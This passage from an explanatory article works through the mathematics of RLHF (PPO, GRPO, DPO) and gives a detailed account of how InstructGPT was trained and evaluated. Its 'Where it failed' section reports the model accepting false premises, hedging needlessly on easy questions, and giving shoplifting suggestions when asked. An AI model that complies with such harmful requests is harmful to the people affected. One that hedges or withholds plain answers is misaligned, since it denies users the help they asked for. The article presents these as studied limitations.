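| C: false sentence | 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Expected reward | | 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.71 |
| KL divergence | | 0 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.72 |

The best policy therefore doesn't simply follow the ranking of the rewards. At $\beta=2$ it still writes B more often than A, because B started with a large lead. The reward's ranking appears instead in how much each probability grew, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note. At $\beta=2$, A's probability is 1.63 times what it was, B's is 0.99 times and C's is 0.60 times. Halpern and colleagues also warn that under a weak penalty even a small error in the reward can move a lot of probability. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here, so a large value in their paper means a weak penalty.)

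### Why training works from samples

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way for real text, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of exactly 100 tokens. Even if $\pi^*$ were known, it would be a table of probabilities for one instruction, and the developer needs one set of network weights that works for every instruction.

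Reinforcement learning approaches the optimum through samples instead. Define a response's penalised reward as

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Its average over the policy's responses is the objective. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the gradient of the objective with respect to the network's weights is also an average over the policy's responses:

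$$\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,\big[\tilde r(x,y)-b(x)\big]\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

Moving the weights a small step in the direction $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ makes $y$ more probable. A few sampled responses give a rough estimate of the whole sum, and $Z(x)$ doesn't appear in it.

The baseline $b(x)$ can be any number that doesn't depend on the response. Subtracting it doesn't change the estimate's average, because the probabilities always sum to 1, but a good choice makes the estimate much less noisy. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the penalty is zero and the average reward is 0.9. Without a baseline, sampling B would push its probability up with a weight of 1. With a baseline of 0.9, the weight is only 0.1, which better reflects that B is only slightly better than average, while A gets 1.1 and C gets −0.9. These differences from the expected reward are called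 advantages.

The closed form also shows where this process stops. At $\pi^*$ with $\beta=1$, the penalised reward is $2-0.86$ for A, $1+0.14$ for B and $0+1.14$ for C. All three equal 1.14, which is $\log Z$, so no response has an advantage over another and further updates leave the policy unchanged.

### One PPO update

InstructGPT's developers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In RLHF, PPO involves four networks: the policy, the frozen reference policy, the reward model and a value function, which is usually another copy of a large language model.

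At the start of an update, the policy writes responses to a batch of instructions, and the program stores the probability of each token it wrote. The policy at this point is $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. The reward model then gives each finished response a single score. A response cut off by the length limit may get an unpredictable score, so Lambert suggests running the reward model only on responses that end properly and penalizing the others.

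Next, the program subtracts the KL cost. A response's probability is a product over tokens, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and each token can carry its own share:

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. With $\beta=1$, a token that has probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference policy lowers the reward by 0.69, while a token with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 raises it by 0.69. The penalty on a single token can be positive or negative, but the average penalty over the policy's own responses cannot be negative.

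The value function supplies the baseline. For each point in a response, it predicts the total reward still to come, $V_t$. Comparing successive predictions gives an estimate of what each token contributed:

$$\delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

This helps PPO deal with sparse feedback, where one score covers a whole paragraph. Suppose the policy writes B, which has a reward of 1, ignoring KL penalties. To keep the arithmetic short, the table treats B as three steps rather than many tokens. The predictions in it are invented.

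| Part of response B | Prediction before | Prediction or reward after | Change $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct opening sentence | 0.9 | 1.6 | +0.7 |
| Start of the digression | 1.6 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Rest of the paragraph | 1.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

The advantage of each step is its own change plus a discounted sum of the later ones, a method called generalised advantage estimation:

$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

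If $\lambda=0$, the opening sentence has an advantage of 0.7, which is reasonable if the value function is accurate. If $\lambda=1$, its advantage is 0.1, the final reward minus the first prediction. This estimate relies less on the value function, but the rambling that followed lowers the good sentence's advantage. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common setting for language models. If each token is a step, a change in predicted reward 100 tokens later then gets less than 1% of the weight of an immediate change.

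Finally, the program changes the policy's weights. It often takes several gradient steps on the same batch, since generating text is expensive, but after the first step the samples come from a policy that no longer exists. PPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_t$ of each token's current probability to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

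where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the given range with the nearer limit. Take $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a token whose old probability was 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the steps raise its probability until it reaches 0.12, where the expression goes flat and the token has no further effect. If its advantage is negative, the same happens at 0.08.

The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. If a good token's probability has fallen from 0.1 to 0.07, the unclipped value, $0.7A_t$, is smaller, so the gradient still pushes the probability back up. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, describes the result as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective. The value function learns alongside the policy by minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. The cycle then repeats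 with fresh samples.

In RLHF, PPO restrains the policy in two ways. Clipping limits how far it moves from the policy that generated the current batch, and the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference policy over the whole of training. Lambert reports that many developers take only one gradient step per batch. Clipping then has no effect, because $\rho_t$ is exactly 1 when the gradient is computed. Tülu 3, an openly documented set of models, was trained with four passes per batch for the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one for the 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

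### GRPO: a group of samples as the baseline

The value function is expensive, because it is typically as large as the policy, and Lambert notes that researchers have not settled how best to train one from a language model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without it. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same instruction, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline:

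$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy answers the sky instruction four times and writes A, B, B and C. The rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. A's advantage is 1.41, C's is −1.41 and each B's is zero. Every token of A gets the same advantage of 1.41, and the rest of the update uses PPO's ratio and clipping. If the responses were C, C, C and B, the mean would be 0.25, the standard deviation 0.43 and B's advantage 1.73. B therefore has no effect in the first group but a strong positive effect in the second. If all four responses had equal rewards, they would have no effect apart from the KL penalty.

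GRPO does not assign credit token by token as PPO does. In B, it raises or lowers the probability of the correct opening and the digression together, and only comparison with other samples can separate them. GRPO therefore usually uses many more samples per instruction than PPO.

Dividing by the standard deviation lets tiny differences in reward, which may be only error in the reward model, affect training as much as large ones. For example, rewards of 1.02, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98 give exactly the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0. The division also has roughly the effect of multiplying the KL penalty's coefficient $\beta$ by each group's standard deviation, so the penalty is weakest relative to the reward when the responses' rewards are closest together. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, but Lambert points out that a hard problem that only one sample solves then counts for less.

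The update also depends on response length, because the standard version averages over the tokens in each response. For the same advantage, each token in a 400-token response gets a quarter of the weight of a token in a 100-token response. Training therefore penalizes a long bad answer less per token than a short one.

GRPO also handles the KL penalty differently. It subtracts the penalty directly from the objective rather than from the reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates the divergence from each sample as

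$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-1.$$

This is never negative, unlike PPO's log-ratio, but over samples from the policy it has the same average.

Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe GRPO as common, but this is an impression of the field rather than a count. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it needs far fewer training resources than PPO. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), a paper on language models and the game of Go, calls it "a widely used RL method", and Lambert writes of its "great popularity" since models trained to reason at length appeared. Developers of the leading commercial models publish too little to show what they use.

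Much of GRPO's popularity comes from mathematics and similar tasks, where a program checks the answer and no learned reward is needed. Developers working on these tasks often remove the KL penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does for mathematical problems with a rule-based check. GRPO's popularity is therefore weaker evidence about how developers train on human preferences.

Recent work has also changed the clipping. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a useful but rare token stops contributing once its probability rises from 0.010 to 0.012, which can slow down learning an important step in an argument. CISPO limits the weight on such a token but always keeps its gradient. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response, because the ratios of single tokens can be erratic in long responses from very large models.

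### DPO: solving for the reward

PPO and GRPO both start with a reward and search for the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, uses the closed form in the other direction. Taking logarithms of $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

This still contains the sum that nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same instruction, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels:

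$$P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_0\mid x)}\right)$$

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute for a given response. DPO therefore puts the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$ and fits it to the comparisons directly, with the same loss as a reward model:

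$$L(\pi)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right)$$

The sky example confirms the algebra. At $\beta=1$, the best policy raises the probability of A from 0.20 to 0.47 and lowers that of B from 0.50 to 0.43. The log-ratios for A, B and C are 0.86, −0.14 and −1.14, which are the rewards 2, 1 and 0, each reduced by $\log Z=1.14$. Because the same amount is subtracted from each reward, the log-ratios of A and B still differ by 1, as do those of B and C.

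DPO needs no separate reward model, value function or sampling during training. The program computes the probabilities of two stored responses under the policy and the reference policy, then updates the policy to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Since the reference policy never changes, the program can calculate its probabilities once and store them. DPO is much simpler to run than PPO, whether or not the resulting models are as good.

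### The reward inside the policy

The policy's implicit reward is $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Putting $\hat r$ into the closed form multiplies each reference probability by $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which gives back $\pi$, with $Z=1$. Any policy that gives nonzero probability to every response the reference policy could write is therefore the best policy for its own implicit reward. A policy and its reference thus determine a reward up to the per-instruction constant $c(x)$, which comparisons also do not determine.

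A developer can score a new response with $\hat r$ by running both networks on it, without training a separate scoring network. The scores are only as good as the training. Raheja and Pochhi warn that $\hat r$ is poorly calibrated for responses the reference policy would rarely write, because it divides by a very small probability.

DPO's equivalence with RLHF also depends on reaching the optimum. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as built in through the reference policy, but Raheja and Pochhi add that it holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the policy during training. The DPO loss has no term that measures the divergence. If the data contain only one comparison, in which A beat B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their log-ratios grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. Identity preference optimisation, a variant of DPO, addresses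 this by training towards a fixed gap.

The loss also does not depend on responses that are missing from the data. Suppose people compared only A and B, and 73% chose A. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10 fits these judgements perfectly, and so does one that gives them 0.10, 0.092 and 0.808. The second policy's log-ratios for A and B are −0.69 and −1.69, which also differ by 1, but it writes the falsehood C about four times out of five. Lambert describes a milder form of this in real training, where the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response fall, the rejected one by more, and some of the lost probability may go to text that nobody judged. Under PPO, a policy that drifted towards C would keep sampling it, and the reward model would score it each time. That helps only if the reward model generalises well enough from other comparisons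 to score C correctly.

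## How did InstructGPT turn the formulation into a working system?

Before InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers had used RLHF on language models for one kind of task at a time, such as continuing a text in a given style or summarising it. Ouyang and colleagues kept most of that method and applied it to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Labelers wrote demonstrations, which the researchers used to fine-tune GPT-3. Labelers then ranked responses from the fine-tuned models, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings to provide the reward for PPO. They trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters this way, all with GPT-3's architecture.

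Developers can in principle repeat the last two steps indefinitely, with labelers ranking the newest policy's responses each time. For InstructGPT, however, most of the ranked responses came from supervised models and only some from PPO-trained ones. The reward model therefore had to score many responses from PPO-trained models, even though little of its training data came from such models.

### Where the prompts came from

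Ouyang and colleagues call the instructions "prompts", since many weren't phrased as requests. A customer might ask for a story about a frog, give two frog stories and leave the model to write a third, or give the opening of a frog story for the model to continue.

Labelers had to write the first prompts for InstructGPT because customers seldom sent plain requests to GPT-3, which didn't follow them reliably. The labelers made up some of the tasks themselves. Other prompts combined an instruction with several worked examples, or were based on uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's API, the service through which customers run its models. OpenAI trained a first model on demonstrations for these prompts and released it in January 2021 in the Playground, a web page for trying out models. Customers then began sending it the plain requests that the researchers needed.

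The team used only prompts from the Playground, where OpenAI repeatedly notified customers that it might train on their prompts. The team left out data from customers' finished products because consent was harder to get there. It also removed near-duplicates that shared a long opening, took at most about 200 prompts from each customer, and filtered personal information out of the training data. No customer contributed to both the training and test prompts, so the tests measured performance on requests from new customers.

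| Training data | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration for each prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Customers supplied only about a ninth of the SFT prompts, and labelers wrote the rest. The labelers' prompts were somewhat less varied than their share suggests, because the researchers made several SFT examples from a single labeler's template by changing the worked examples in it. The researchers trained the reward model mainly on customers' prompts and used only customers' prompts for PPO. The SFT demonstrations were mostly short, with a median length of 18 tokens for labelers' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. An automatic classifier identified about 96% of all the prompts as English, and the researchers think the true share may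 be 99% or higher.

Because the reward model scores whatever the policy writes, PPO could use its 31,144 prompts at no cost in labelers' time.

### The labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. To screen candidates, Ouyang and colleagues measured how closely each one agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and how to rank responses. They also graded each candidate's replies to a few delicate prompts and asked which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge. The rough cut-offs were 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but the final choice was subjective.

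This procedure favoured people who noticed offensive content, which was its stated purpose, and people who already judged responses much as the researchers did. Of the 19 labelers who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

For each prompt, a labeler scored every response from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for specific faults, then ranked the responses. The researchers encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. They kept the labeling team small so they could talk to its members often, and they answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

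### Fitting one reward model

Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank responses so that they could collect comparisons faster. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The 33,207 prompts therefore gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, before the researchers discarded ties.

These comparisons aren't independent, but the team at first treated them as if they were, shuffling all the pairs into one dataset. With nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight pairs, so a single pass through the data could update the network on the same text eight times. The reward model overfitted, learning the particular responses instead of what made some better than others.

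The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. The network scores each of the nine responses once, the program computes the Bradley–Terry loss for all 36 pairs from those scores, and the average loss contributes to a single update. Averaging also stops a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. Processing the pairs together took much less computation, because the network read each response once instead of eight times, and the trained network predicted new comparisons far better. Even so, it overfit if trained for more than one pass through the data.

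Policies of all three sizes learned from the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted comparisons more accurately, but its training was less stable, which mattered especially because PPO's value function started from the reward model's weights. A reward model and value function of that size would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In early trials, 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies, and using the same one for every policy made it easier to isolate the effect of policy size.

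Comparisons don't determine the reward's overall level, so as a last adjustment the researchers shifted all the scores to give the labelers' demonstrations an average of zero. A positive score then means the reward model rates a response above the average demonstration. The shift adds the same constant to every score and doesn't determine the separate constant $c(x)$ for each prompt, so scores for different prompts are still not strictly comparable.

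### Training the policy and the alignment tax

PPO started from a version of GPT-3 that had made two passes through the demonstrations, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. The SFT model that the team later used as a baseline was a separate model that had made 16 passes. That baseline was overfitted after the first pass, judging by its loss on demonstrations held back from training. The researchers kept training it because further passes raised both its reward-model score and labelers' ratings, even though it became less accurate at predicting the held-back demonstrations.

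During PPO, the policy generated about 256,000 responses, roughly eight for each prompt, in batches of 512. The program split each batch into eight minibatches and took one gradient step on each. The policy had changed by the second step, so PPO's clipping could take effect.

The KL penalty had a weight of $\beta=0.02$. Under the closed-form solution for the best policy, an extra unit of reward would then multiply a response's odds relative to another response by $e^{50}$, so the short training run of about 500 batches probably did much to keep the policy near its starting point. The penalty still mattered, because labelers' ratings were poor at both $\beta=0$ and $\beta=2$ and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

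Training on customers' prompts made the models worse at other things. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax", and they wanted to reduce it because developers might otherwise prefer a more capable model that was less aligned with its users. Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds a term to the objective that rewards the policy for predicting GPT-3's original training text:

$$\text{reward}-\text{KL penalty}+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{w\sim\mathcal D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(w)\big]$$

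Here $w$ is a text from the original training data, and $\gamma$, which the team set to 27.8, controls the term's weight. Training used eight of these texts for every response the policy wrote, which doubled the training time. "InstructGPT" normally refers to the models trained this way.

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four public benchmarks, with worked examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test answering questions about a passage, HellaSwag tests choosing a sensible continuation, and the last row gives scores for translation.

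| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

PPO-ptx recovered most of the benchmark performance that PPO had lost, and labelers liked its responses about as much as PPO's. It recovered less when the prompt contained no worked examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8 and PPO-ptx 15.2. Training on demonstrations alone produced nearly all of that loss, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause of these losses.

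The researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty, which holds the policy closer to the model it came from. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even 100 times the usual weight did not restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it sharply lowered the reward. Measuring the divergence from GPT-3 itself made little difference. The penalty probably failed because it is an average over responses to customers' prompts, so it doesn't directly limit how the model handles a reading-comprehension question or a French sentence. The original training text covers a much wider range, but it also contains things the developers don't want, and the researchers warn that PPO-ptx may make some undesirable behaviour more likely.

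### What labelers preferred

The main test used prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time (95% confidence interval). They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

GPT-3 may look weak in this test only because nobody had shown it what to do, so Ouyang and colleagues also gave it a "few-shot" prefix, a set of examples placed before each prompt. Two of the researchers competed to find the best prefix, spending an hour each, and the winner was the one whose responses the reward model scored highest. InstructGPT still won 71 ± 4% of the time. This comparison is fairer because the original 85% includes many cases where GPT-3 failed to treat the prompt as a request.

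The test prompts also favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for an earlier InstructGPT model. So the team repeated the test with prompts customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

InstructGPT beat the models trained on FLAN's and T0's public datasets by a wider margin than the SFT model had, winning 78 ± 4% of comparisons with the FLAN version and 79 ± 4% with the T0 version. On the 1-to-7 scale, the FLAN and T0 versions scored about the same as GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix. More data of the same type would probably not have helped, because the FLAN version's reward-model score stopped rising after 400,000 of its roughly one million examples.

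Shared prompts explain only part of the SFT model's lead over those two, because few of its prompts came from customers, though labelers wrote some of the others to match uses that API applicants had described. InstructGPT had a clearer advantage from shared prompts, since its reward model and PPO prompts came mostly from customers. It won 73.4 ± 2% of the time against the SFT model. The two models also differed in their supervised training and in how the team selected the final version, so this figure doesn't isolate what reinforcement learning added. The team picked the InstructGPT versions with the best human ratings and the SFT versions with the best reward-model scores.

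The labelers' tick-boxes partly explain their preference for InstructGPT. It attempted the right task more often than GPT-3, and more often obeyed stated limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs, and wrote in a way that suited a customer assistant. In tasks that should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising an article, it made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3.

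Its record on truthfulness outside such tasks is less clear. The researchers tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch models repeating common falsehoods. In their introduction, they report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but when discussing the human ratings, they call the improvements "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. They also thank two outside colleagues for pointing out that the automatic scoring had overstated the gains, so the more modest description is probably safer.

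Toxicity depended on what the prompt asked for. The team gave the models sentence openings to complete and scored the outputs with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, and a higher score means more toxic text.

| Request | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the sentence respectfully | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| No added request | 0.231 | 0.234 |
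| Complete it with biased and offensive language | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful and much more toxic when asked to be offensive. It had become better at following both requests. With neither request, it was no less toxic than GPT-3. It also showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

All this took little computation compared with the original training. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day), while the 175-billion-parameter SFT model took 4.9 and the PPO-ptx model 60. Since the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues argue that human feedback was a better investment than a larger model, at least for their customers' mix of tasks. Their computation figures don't include the labelers' wages.

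### Where it failed

InstructGPT often accepted false premises. When asked "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?", it wrote that there was no clear answer but listed several theories, including that eating a sock might help the brain leave its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few questions with false premises for the model to learn to reject them.

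It also hedged on questions with a plain answer. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this and discussed the cannonball's size, weight and density before finally saying that the pumpkin would be destroyed. The researchers had told labelers to favour responses that admitted uncertainty, and they think the reward model learned to favour hedging in general, even on easy questions.

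The model also had difficulty with prompts that set several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, and with limits that are hard for language models to track, such as a fixed number of sentences. The researchers proposed having people deliberately search for prompts that make the model fail and adding them to the training data. They expected this to dramatically reduce both hedging and the acceptance of false premises.

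InstructGPT sometimes followed kinds of instructions that were rare in its training data. It answered questions about computer code and wrote a story in French when asked to in French. But when given a similar request in Swedish, it responded mostly in English. These are selected examples, and the team did not measure how often the model succeeded at following such instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues consider compliance with harmful requests perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation. When prompted for ways to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 unhelpfully continued with a list of similar questions. InstructGPT followed the instruction and gave a paragraph of suggestions, which may well have earned a high reward under the priorities that labelers used during training.

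### What stood in for the latent reward

The latent reward $R(x,y)$ is how good a response is for the person who asked. For InstructGPT, the evidence about this reward came from contractors who had never met that person. These labelers read each prompt, guessed what the person wanted, and judged the responses using OpenAI's guidelines. They could skip a prompt if its purpose was very unclear, and they marked 7.9% of prompts in the test set as unclear in intent.

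Labelers were told to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what the researchers "really care about". In those evaluations, they were to choose a more helpful response over a more truthful or harmless one only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

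The researchers kept the order unchanged during training because teaching a model to refuse requires difficult decisions. The right level of caution depends on the application, and a model may learn to refuse harmless requests as well. PPO therefore trained the model to a different standard from the one used in evaluation. The two standards probably agree on most ordinary requests. Labelers marked only 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, and a request for a frog story seldom requires a choice between helping and avoiding harm. The standards differ most on prompts like the one about shoplifting. The evaluation guidelines also said that a response should correct a false premise, which the model had little opportunity to learn from the training data.

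The labelers who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. To see how well a reward model captured their preferences, the team divided them into five groups and trained on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time, about as often as another labeler would have agreed with them. If labelers err independently about 16% of the time, as 73% agreement would imply, a perfect reward model would have matched them 84% of the time. A model that matched them 72.4% of the time would have picked the better response in about 83% of pairs, roughly as often as a single labeler.

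For the fifth group, whose data the reward model hadn't seen, accuracy fell only to 69.6%. The team also hired a separate set of labelers who produced no training data and took no screening test. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers did, and agreed with each other slightly more often, at 77.3 ± 1.3%. These two results are good evidence that InstructGPT had learned more than the quirks of its 40 labelers, but weaker evidence about what the public would prefer, because the new labelers came from the same two companies.

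Ouyang and colleagues say explicitly that they aligned the model to a particular group and not to human values in general. The labelers' preferences shaped it directly, and the researchers' preferences shaped it through the guidelines and their answers in the chat room. Customers influenced it by choosing what to ask, and a customer's aims may conflict with those of the people who use its product. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which skewed the group towards the company's networks.

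To save money, usually only one labeler judged each set of responses, so the dataset doesn't show which comparisons people would have disagreed about. The reward model had to treat each labeler's ranking as a noisy measurement of a single $R$. The researchers doubted that the average preference was always the right target. They suggested that when a text mostly affects a minority group, the preferences of labelers from that group might deserve more weight.

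### Which "instruct" models used PPO

The InstructGPT models that OpenAI offered to customers differed from the ones in the paper. When OpenAI made them the default on its API in January 2022, it described RLHF as the core technique, but said in a footnote that the deployed models had been trained on the same human feedback by a "similar but slightly different training method". It explained the difference about ten months later in an index of its models for researchers.

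| Model | Method |
|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | SFT on demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 | "FeedME": SFT on demonstrations and on model responses that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO with a reward model trained on comparisons |

FeedME, short for "feedback made easy", has people score the model's responses, adds the top-scored ones to the demonstrations, and trains the model to imitate the combined set. It needs neither a reward model nor PPO. *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, by Scale, which supplied some of OpenAI's labelers, makes the same distinction between the last two models and calls text-davinci-003 "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model".

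Many researchers had assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model too. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* is a correction by someone who had for months attributed the model's oddly repetitive behaviour to RLHF in discussions with dozens of people, none of whom objected. RLHF may still have contributed to the behaviour. Leike said the top-rated responses came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those had undergone RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up the behaviour by imitating them.

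People disagree about whether OpenAI misled them. In the discussion *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one participant argues that the company told no explicit lie, but that its documentation made the mistake easy and that it did little as an organisation to correct it. Another replies that practically everyone made the mistake between January and October 2022. The footnote supports the claim that OpenAI told no explicit lie, but nobody could have worked out from it that the deployed models were trained without reinforcement learning.

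The 85% and 71% preferences are for the paper's PPO-ptx models. The instruct models' popularity with customers for most of 2022 came from supervised training on selected responses, so it doesn't show that PPO worked. Comparing text-davinci-002 with the original GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of the supervised training, because the two had different base models. According to OpenAI's documentation, which a Microsoft moderator repeated in answer to Machida's question *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* (2023), text-davinci-002 was built on code-davinci-002, a newer base model trained on both text and code.

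OpenAI later replaced text-davinci-003 with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. In an announcement reproduced by the blogger Durner, OpenAI described the new model's training as similar to that of earlier instruct models "such as the text-davinci series". That series included both FeedME and PPO models, so the description doesn't show which method OpenAI used.

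## Why optimise a learned reward instead of imitating good answers?

Researchers often justify RLHF by pointing to the systems that already use it. Dubois and colleagues, for example, chose to study learning from comparisons because of its "central role" in recent instruction-following models. That is a sensible reason to study a method, but not a reason to prefer RLHF to SFT, which is simpler. Dubois and colleagues also mention that text-davinci-002's success without PPO led some people to question the importance of reinforcement learning. There are better arguments for RLHF, and experiments have tested some of them.

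### What a reward offers that demonstrations lack

One argument is that judging is easier than writing. A person who can't write a good sonnet may still be able to tell which of two sonnets is better. A policy that imitates demonstrations perfectly is only as good as the people who wrote them, while a policy trained on a reward learned from annotators' comparisons can in principle do better than the annotators could. This advantage shrinks when judging takes the same knowledge as writing. Someone who doesn't know why the sky is blue can't write response A, the correct sentence, and may not prefer it to response C, the false one about the sea.

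Most requests have many good answers, but the SFT loss depends only on the probability of the demonstration, so it doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones among the rest. Suppose a policy has a separate adjustable score for each response to the sky prompt and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. The initial probabilities are 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B (correct but rambling) and 0.3 for C, and the only demonstration is A. The table shows how the first small training step changes each score, up to a common factor.

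| Response | Latent reward | Starting probability | Step under SFT on A | Step under expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 | +0.80 | +0.22 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | −0.50 | +0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.27 |

SFT lowers the score of B more than that of C only because B was already more probable. Training on the reward raises B's score slightly and lowers C's. This difference would not matter if SFT ran until the policy always wrote A, since that policy is also the best one. But one network has to answer every instruction, and it rarely fits all its demonstrations. If it gives A a probability of 0.9, its SFT loss is 0.105 whether the remaining 10% goes to rambling or to falsehoods.

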